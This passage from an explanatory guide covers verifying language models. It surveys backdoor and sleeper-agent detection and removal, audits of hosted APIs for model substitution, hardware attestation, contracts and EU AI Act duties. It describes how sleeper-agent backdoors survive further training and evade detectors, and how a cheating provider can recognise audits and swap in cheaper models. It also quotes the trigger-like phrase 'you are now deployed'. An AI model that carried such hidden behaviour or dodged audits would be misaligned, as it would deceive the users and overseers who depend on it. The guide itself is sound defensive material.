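TrojAI provides the best independent tests, because NIST ran the teams' detectors on models that the teams hadn't seen. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast and doesn't require running the model, but it works best on small models and with a set of similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to an input that could cause it. It was arguably more successful, especially on larger models, but it takes much more computing.

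In a 2024 round on language models, where the triggers worked more than 95% of the time, the top four teams' detectors separated clean from poisoned models perfectly. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst result was close to random guessing. In an earlier round, with models that answer questions about a text, the detectors' performance dropped only slightly. A weak backdoor is still useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly, such as someone who sends the charity 20 letters and may need only one of them to work.

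Reese and colleagues also found that detectors often adapted too closely to the models used to develop them, and that a method built for images needed a lot of work to handle text. They call large language models an unsolved security problem and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for these models. Microsoft's results, published weeks later, suggest that this view is too pessimistic for triggers that are fixed phrases. It may well be right for triggers based on a topic or the course of a conversation.

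Several detection methods have excellent reported results but need examples of the trigger. TrojAI's evaluators trained simple classifiers on models' internal signals to recognise when a backdoor was active. The median score was 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports nearly perfect separation of triggered and normal prompts in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, again with known triggers. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tested its detector on only 40 answers to five prompts, with the known trigger present for half the answers. These studies help researchers understand backdoors, but the methods are less useful to users, who would need to know the trigger already.

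Two papers describe partial exceptions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar classifiers that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with a score above 0.99, even when their training examples didn't contain the trigger. It cautions that this result may not hold for other models or for a backdoor trained to evade the classifier. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method for finding text related to the trigger. For a sleeper agent with a deployment marker, it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but a human tester could use them to guide the search for the trigger.

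The charity's volunteer probably couldn't run any of these. Microsoft's scanner is the most practical, since it needs no training and no second model. But it reads internal signals that ordinary chat programs don't show, so someone would need to load the full model in a programming library and interpret the results. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the research as groundwork for a practical scanner. A model hub or a large company could run such a tool on many models and publish the results, which would help the charity much more than running it alone.

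### Pruning, compressing, fine-tuning and comparing

Users who can't find a backdoor can try to remove it. The joint guidance from the eight national agencies, including NCSC New Zealand, recommends pruning, compressing and fine-tuning a model before use to help against some poisoning attacks. It also suggests training several models on different data and comparing them.

**Fine-tuning** has the worst record at removing backdoors. *Sleeper Agents* showed that backdoors can survive several kinds of further training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any neural network, making it only slightly larger, so that the standard training method doesn't change it. This construction is theoretical, and a user who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that it wasn't changing. A more practical worry, mentioned in *You Are the Trigger* (2026), is that fine-tuning can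 itself be the trigger, so a model that behaved well before may misbehave afterwards.

Specialised training is better at removing backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a method that disturbs the model's internal signals during training, which improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning on the charity's letters doesn't do this, so the charity shouldn't expect it to remove a backdoor.

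**Pruning** removes weights or units that seem unimportant. This can work if the backdoor depends on parts that normal use doesn't need, but users can't easily identify those parts without the trigger. *LLM Forensics* found that features which detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour that follows, so removing them may not stop the behaviour. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance, and that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean.

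**Compression** includes quantising, which the charity has to do anyway. Low precision doesn't prevent backdoors. The Microsoft researchers planted them in models whose main weights they stored at four bits, and the trigger worked on at least 98% of prompts. Quantising a model after someone has poisoned it may still disrupt a fragile backdoor, but it can also activate behaviour that an attacker designed to appear after quantising. The charity therefore shouldn't count compression as a safety measure.

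**Comparing models** is the most useful of the four for a small organisation, because it can work when a trigger appears, even if nobody knows what the trigger is. The agencies warn that training several models may be impractical in lower-risk situations, but the charity could download a second one. Both models would summarise each letter, and ordinary software would compare the dates and amounts in the summaries. If a letter sets off a backdoor in one model, the other will probably still report the deadline, and a caseworker can look into the difference.

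If each model independently made a serious error on 2% of letters, they would disagree on about 4%, or 80 of the charity's 2,000 letters a year, which is a manageable number to check. The method fails if both models have the same backdoor, so they should come from different developers and not be built from the same earlier model. Even then, both developers may have trained on the same poisoned web pages.

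### Few backdoors, or few discoveries

The malicious models described in earlier sections hid their harm in Python code, pickles, chat templates or attached programs. None had a confirmed backdoor in its weights. Two of the poisoned models in Microsoft's study came from Hugging Face, but researchers had made them to reproduce *Sleeper Agents*. The joint guidance says that attackers are already poisoning training data, but does not name any language model that has a backdoor as a result. Confirmed cases in publicly shared language models therefore seem rare or absent.

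One explanation is that backdoors in weights are rare because attackers have easier methods. An attacker can steal passwords with a short script, or add hidden instructions by altering a template, which requires no training. A backdoor in the weights takes more work, and the attacker then has to get the trigger to a model that somebody is using.

The other explanation is that people rarely find them. Hubs scan mainly for harmful code, which a backdoor in the weights doesn't need. Microsoft and the TrojAI teams mostly tested their detectors on models that researchers had poisoned, so their results don't show how many ordinary public models have backdoors. A well-made backdoor might also look like an occasional mistake. If the charity's model left out one lender's deadline, the caseworker would probably correct the summary without investigating.

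It is unclear from the evidence whether backdoors are rare or common but hidden, but the decision is the same for the charity's current use. If they are rare, the charity gains more from testing for ordinary errors than from searching for triggers. If they are common, the damage is still limited because the model has no network access and the caseworker has the letter. It makes sense to use the developer's original weights, keep those limits in place, and record serious errors by sender so that a pattern involving one lender is easier to notice.

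Even if backdoors are rare across millions of public models, an attacker has much more to gain from putting one in a model that a bank uses to approve loans, so the bank can learn little about its own risk from the average. A clean scan is also weak evidence that the model is safe if scans miss many backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues advise anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party to assume that it may have a backdoor.

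For the bank, this means designing the system so that a backdoor in one model isn't enough to get a loan approved. Fixed rules could check income and loan size, a second model from a different source could assess the same application, and a person could decide any case where their results disagree. The bank can also afford specialists to scan the weights and try likely triggers. If it can't set up such checks, it shouldn't let a model from an untrusted source make the decision, however well the model scores on ordinary applications.

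## Checking a model that runs on someone else's servers

The charity could avoid handling model files by paying a company to run the model. It would then see only the model's answers and have no file to hash, scan or put in a sandbox. The provider can replace the model, store its weights at lower precision, filter inputs and outputs, or add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that customers usually can't see.

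Suppose the office computer is too slow, and the charity considers a hosted copy of the same open-weight model. The manager needs to know whether the service runs the model it names, whether it will still run that model next month, and what the provider does with clients' letters. Testing the service's answers can help identify the model and detect later changes, but it can't show what happens to the letters, because a provider can return the same summaries whether it keeps the letters or deletes them.

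### Why simple checks fail

Asking a model what it is is not a reliable way to identify it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025) asked each of several open-weight models 500 times. The models could name their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of their answers about size or precision were right. A provider can also influence the answer with a hidden instruction. When the researchers added "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI", models from other companies identified themselves correctly much less often.

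Benchmarks are little better at exposing a compressed copy. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge at full precision and 77.8% at 8-bit precision. Checking whether two copies give identical answers doesn't work either. The researchers put 100 questions to two models on their own machines and on several commercial services, with randomness switched off, and the outputs never matched exactly. Different hardware and software round numbers differently, which can change one word and then the rest of the answer.

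### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

Because honest copies also vary, a test has to ask whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this in five steps:

1. Choose the prompts. Their main test uses 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asks the model to continue each one.
2. Run a trusted copy, such as the developer's published weights, and collect ten answers to each prompt.
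3. Collect ten answers to each prompt from the service, with the same settings.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets. The test lines up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same character.
5. Shuffle all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and measure the distance again. Repeating this many times shows how large the distance gets by chance.

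The distance in step 4 is

D = a + b − 2c

where a is the average agreement between two answers from the trusted copy, b is the same for two answers from the service, and c is the average agreement across the two sets. If both sets come from the same model, all three should be about equal and D should be close to zero. Suppose a is 0.14, b is 0.16 and c is 0.12, so D is 0.06. If only 8 of 1,000 random splits give a distance that large, chance is a poor explanation.

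In simulations, the test detected a typical quantised or watermarked model 77% of the time. It always detected a swap between model families, but detected swaps between close relatives in the Llama family only about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Every Perplexity service failed, while every service from Microsoft's Azure and from Together AI passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses.

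These results are out of date, because providers have changed their models and software many times since. They also don't show that 11 services swapped the model. Answers from Perplexity's copy of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. But the Perplexity answers were also less varied than the reference answers, which a different sampling setting could explain.

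The charity would need to choose its reference carefully, because an honest provider running the model at full precision could fail if the volunteer compared its service with the four-bit copy on the office computer.

### Honest services that look dishonest

Providers often don't document the sampling settings, repetition penalties and default system prompts they choose. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish the effects of these choices from those of a partial swap, in which the provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. A hidden setting tends to shift all the answers in the same direction, while a partial swap adds a few answers that the named model would be unlikely to give.

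Their test needs the named model's weights. It runs each answer through the model and scores it as

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

Here s measures how improbable each token is under the model, H is the expected value of s at that point, and σ² is the variance of s. An ordinary answer from the named model scores near zero. The test first finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch centre on zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. For long answers from one of the two models in the study, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, six such answers out of 200 were enough to raise an alarm.

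The researchers set these limits by running each model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. On 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a provider swapped 10% of its answers, the test caught it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials. The requests cost less than 16 US cents, and the test also needed a few minutes on a powerful graphics card.

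The test performed worst when the substitute was the previous Qwen release, served from the developer's own platform. With long answers, it caught the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older model. It also flagged one service in 79% to 99% of audits, depending on the type of request, although that service documents that it adds a system prompt. The study comes from a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, and outsiders have not yet confirmed its results. The charity couldn't easily run the test, since the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take up about 54 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision.

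*AgentProv* (2026) also reports that system prompts cause false accusations. It tests which tools a model chooses rather than what the model writes, and it told apart all 630 pairs of models in its experiment. This test is better suited to companies that run agents than to a charity that only wants summaries.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI develops the open-weight Kimi models, which other companies also host. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes widespread differences between the company's own service and theirs, and traces many of the early complaints to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot published a tool for testing vendors. An early version, described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends a fixed set of Moonshot's prompts to a vendor and compares the vendor's tool calls with stored responses from Moonshot's own service.

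In Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* results from 15 November 2025, Moonshot's own service made 1,958 tool calls and the vendor Fireworks made 1,703, all in the right format. The two services behaved differently, but the counts don't show why. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, by the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, links one case of poor results to an incompatible chat template rather than a swapped model.

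Moonshot competes with these vendors in selling access to Kimi and uses its own service as the standard, so customers should keep that in mind when reading its comparisons. The comparisons are still useful to people who can't run the tests themselves. The current set of tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

### Closed models and their resellers

Nobody outside the developer has a trusted copy of a closed model. A customer can compare a reseller with the developer's own service, or compare the developer's service today with the same service last month. Neither comparison shows that the developer is running the model described in its announcement.

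Comparing resellers with the official service can still expose serious problems. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. (An API is the interface one program uses to send requests to another.) They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and tested three in depth, with eight models on each.

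The main test compared answers to chosen questions with a database of known models' answers. In 11 of the 24 combinations of service and model, the answers looked like those of a different model from the one advertised. On two of the services, "GPT-5" most resembled a small open-weight model called GLM-4-9B. Two services seemed to answer requests for Gemini 2.0 Flash with the newer 2.5 Flash, so not every apparent substitute was a downgrade.

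In a controlled trial where the researchers knew which services had swapped models, this test wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of swaps. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged about 5% and missed 19% in the same trial. The trial covered only three kinds of swap, so the error rates could be higher for other kinds. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues treat a match with another model as supporting evidence of a swap, not proof.

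A service can pass an identity test and still be unfit for use. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, but they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The researchers couldn't establish the cause. For a hospital, testing a service on medical questions would be more useful than testing its identity.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) takes a similar approach with reference records for 16 models, and also estimates what share of a service's answers comes from a substitute. But the charity can protect itself against resellers more simply by buying from the developer or from a cloud company that the developer names as a partner. This also keeps an unknown intermediary from reading the letters. Individuals ran 15 of the 17 shadow services without clearly identifying themselves.

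### What a cheating provider can do

A provider that wants to cheat can plan for these tests. Cai and colleagues describe three ways:

- The provider recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the genuine model.
- It answers a small, random share of requests with the cheaper model, and lowers that share when a customer's requests look like an audit.
- It stops supplying information that testers need, such as the probabilities that the model gave to each word.

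When only 20% of the answers, chosen at random, came from a compressed model, Gao and colleagues' test raised an alarm about as often as it would for an honest service. Cai and colleagues also had little success using the test to detect compressed versions of smaller models, even when those versions supplied every answer.

Customers can make audits harder to recognise. Ten copies of the same odd prompt sent within a minute stand out, so testers should spread them over several days among ordinary requests. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) and the one by Mei and colleagues each need only one answer per prompt, so testers can use prompts that resemble their normal work. A provider that can't tell an audit from real work has to treat both the same way, though it can still limit its use of a substitute model to a small share of answers.

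### Noticing when a service changes

It is usually easier to find out whether a service has changed than to prove which model it runs. To detect a change, the customer needs only a record of how the service behaved before, not a trusted copy of the model.

Many changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic that made some of Claude's answers worse in 2025. The faults affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak and went undetected for weeks. In three incidents the same year, an altered system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok reached the public.

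Their monitoring method looks for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to come next. With the temperature at its minimum, most prompts always produce the same first word, but these prompts sometimes produce one word and sometimes another. Even a tiny change to the model can make it produce the same word every time. The method tries short prompts three times each, keeps five that give varying answers, and samples each of these 50 times as a baseline. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt.

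A simplified case shows why so few answers are enough. If an unchanged model picks between two words with equal chance, the chance that it gives the same word three times in a row on one prompt is 1/4. The chance that it does so on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about once in 1,000 checks. So if the answers to all five prompts suddenly stop varying, something has probably changed.

The researchers checked 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI had publicly announced one of these changes, which sent requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model. A customer who chose that version and missed the announcement would have unknowingly used another model under the old name. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per service per year, but the method finds suitable prompts on only about three-quarters of services. Some providers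 also publish the probabilities behind each word. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these to detect changes as small as one step of further training.

| Test | Requests to the service | Reference | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 200 to 250 | Answers from a trusted copy | The answers differ, for whatever reason |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 | The full weights of the named model | Too many answers look unusual for that model |
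| Chauvin and colleagues | 15 per check, after the set-up | The same service at an earlier date | Something has changed since then |

An alarm from the monitoring method doesn't reveal whether the service got better or worse. The charity would learn more from a simple routine of its own:

1. Write 20 imaginary letters with known deadlines and amounts.
2. Choose a dated version of the model if the provider offers one. OpenAI, for example, has sold a version of GPT-5 under the name `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, which should stay the same when the plain name moves on to a newer model.
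3. Send all the letters on several different days in the first week, with the same prompt and settings, to see how much the summaries vary normally.
4. Send them again every week. A short program can check the deadlines and amounts and e-mail the manager if letters that always passed begin to fail.
5. Save the answers, along with the date and any version name that the service returns.

A dated model name is only the provider's promise that the model won't change, and that promise doesn't cover faults in the provider's equipment. When the provider retires a version, the replacement needs the full test. The NSA and its partner agencies also recommend full testing before any move to a new version.

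### A signed statement from the processor

Hardware attestation could provide much stronger evidence than any test on answers. Some processors can run software in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. Attestation is a signed statement of what is running there:

1. The machine computes hashes of the software and weights as it loads them into the protected area.
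2. The processor signs those hashes with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with published ones.
4. The customer then sends requests over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area, so that another machine can't quietly answer instead.

If all this works, the provider can't use a different model for some requests or treat test questions differently without changing the hashes. Attestation can also keep the provider from reading letters, if the attested software doesn't store them or pass them on. The customer has to trust the manufacturer instead of the provider, and somebody has to inspect the software and publish the right hashes. As with a checksum on a downloaded file, a match doesn't show that the model is accurate or free of backdoors.

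Anyone can compute the expected hash of an open-weight model's weights. The developer of a closed model could publish a hash without publishing the weights. Customers could then see whether the model had changed, but they would still have to trust the developer's account of what the model is.

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown from this protection on one NVIDIA graphics processor running a small Llama model. With 64 requests at a time, which is closer to commercial use, the protected system produced about 3% less text per second. They consider adoption by providers the main obstacle. NVIDIA has built the feature into its Hopper and Blackwell processors, and Microsoft's Azure cloud rents out protected machines on which a large customer can run an open-weight model itself. Apple uses attestation for Private Cloud Compute, the servers behind some of the AI features on its devices. A customer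 who only buys answers from a hosted model usually gets no attestation statement and has to ask whether the provider offers one.

The protection may not stop a determined host. Researchers have extracted secret keys from some protected processors by attaching equipment to the computer's memory, and a hosting company has the physical access this requires.

### Documents and contract terms

Without attestation, customers have to rely on documents and promises for anything they can't learn from the model's answers. Many developers publish a system card, a report on how they tested a model and what risks they found. The card describes the model as the developer tested it, so it may not apply to another company's copy with a different system prompt. An independent security report, such as a SOC 2 report, covers how a provider controls access to its systems, but it normally doesn't establish which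 model answers a request.

A contract can make a provider's promises enforceable. NCSC New Zealand and its partner agencies suggest terms that restrict the use of customers' data for training, specify where the provider keeps the data, grant audit rights and require the service to continue through disruptions. They also want suppliers to report security incidents when they discover them. For a hosted model, the contract should also name the exact version and its precision, and require notice before either changes.

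A provider that promises not to train on the charity's data may still keep letters for a month to look for misuse, let its staff read some of them, or pass them to a subcontractor. The charity should ask about storage, deletion, access and subcontractors separately. A right to audit the provider helps only if the customer can pay someone competent to do the audit.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

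Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models to give documentation to "downstream providers", the businesses that build those models into their own AI systems. The documentation must cover what the model can and can't do, which uses are acceptable, how to integrate it and, in general terms, what data went into it. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of free, open-source models with public weights are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

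A company that builds a letter-summarising product on someone else's model can ask for these documents. An office that only uses the finished product is a deployer, so it has to rely on what the product's maker passes on.

Deployers have duties of their own if the use is high-risk, such as deciding who gets a loan, a job or a public benefit. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, make sure any input data they control is suitable, and monitor how the system works. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they find a serious risk, they must suspend use and notify the provider.

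These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as those above, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. A charity that works only in Britain would normally fall outside the Act, and summaries for a caseworker who also reads the letter are unlikely to count as high-risk. A public authority in the EU that uses a model to assess benefit claims should prepare now, because it will need contracts that give it the logs and instructions.

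### Who can ask for what

A bank that spends millions a year on a hosted model can negotiate terms and send specialists to check that they are met. The charity could open an ordinary API account and use it to run tests and choose a dated version, but it couldn't change the contract. A person using a chat app has the fewest options. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that end users of commercial services typically see only a fixed interface and can't control how the model samples its answers, which most of the tests above require.

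| Concern | Large customer | Small organisation with an API account | Person using a chat app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the named model? | Require attestation, or audit the service | Buy from the developer or an official partner | Use the developer's own app |
| Has it changed? | Negotiate a fixed version and a notice period | Choose a dated version; run weekly prompts | Read release notes; repeat a few saved questions in a new chat |
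| What happens to the data? | Negotiate limits on storage, training and access | Read the business terms; choose the strictest settings | Turn off training if possible; leave out private details |
| What if the service ends? | Require a period of continued service | Keep a tested alternative | Save anything important elsewhere |

Repeating saved questions is a rough check. A chat app may remember earlier conversations or search the web, so a different answer doesn't necessarily mean a different model. The user should turn these features off for the comparison and ask each question several times before concluding that the model has changed.

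Consumer and business accounts from the same company can have different data terms. If the charity pays for an account with stricter terms but a caseworker pastes a letter into a free app at home, the consumer terms apply to that letter. The charity needs a rule about which accounts staff may use, and an approved tool convenient enough that staff will follow the rule.
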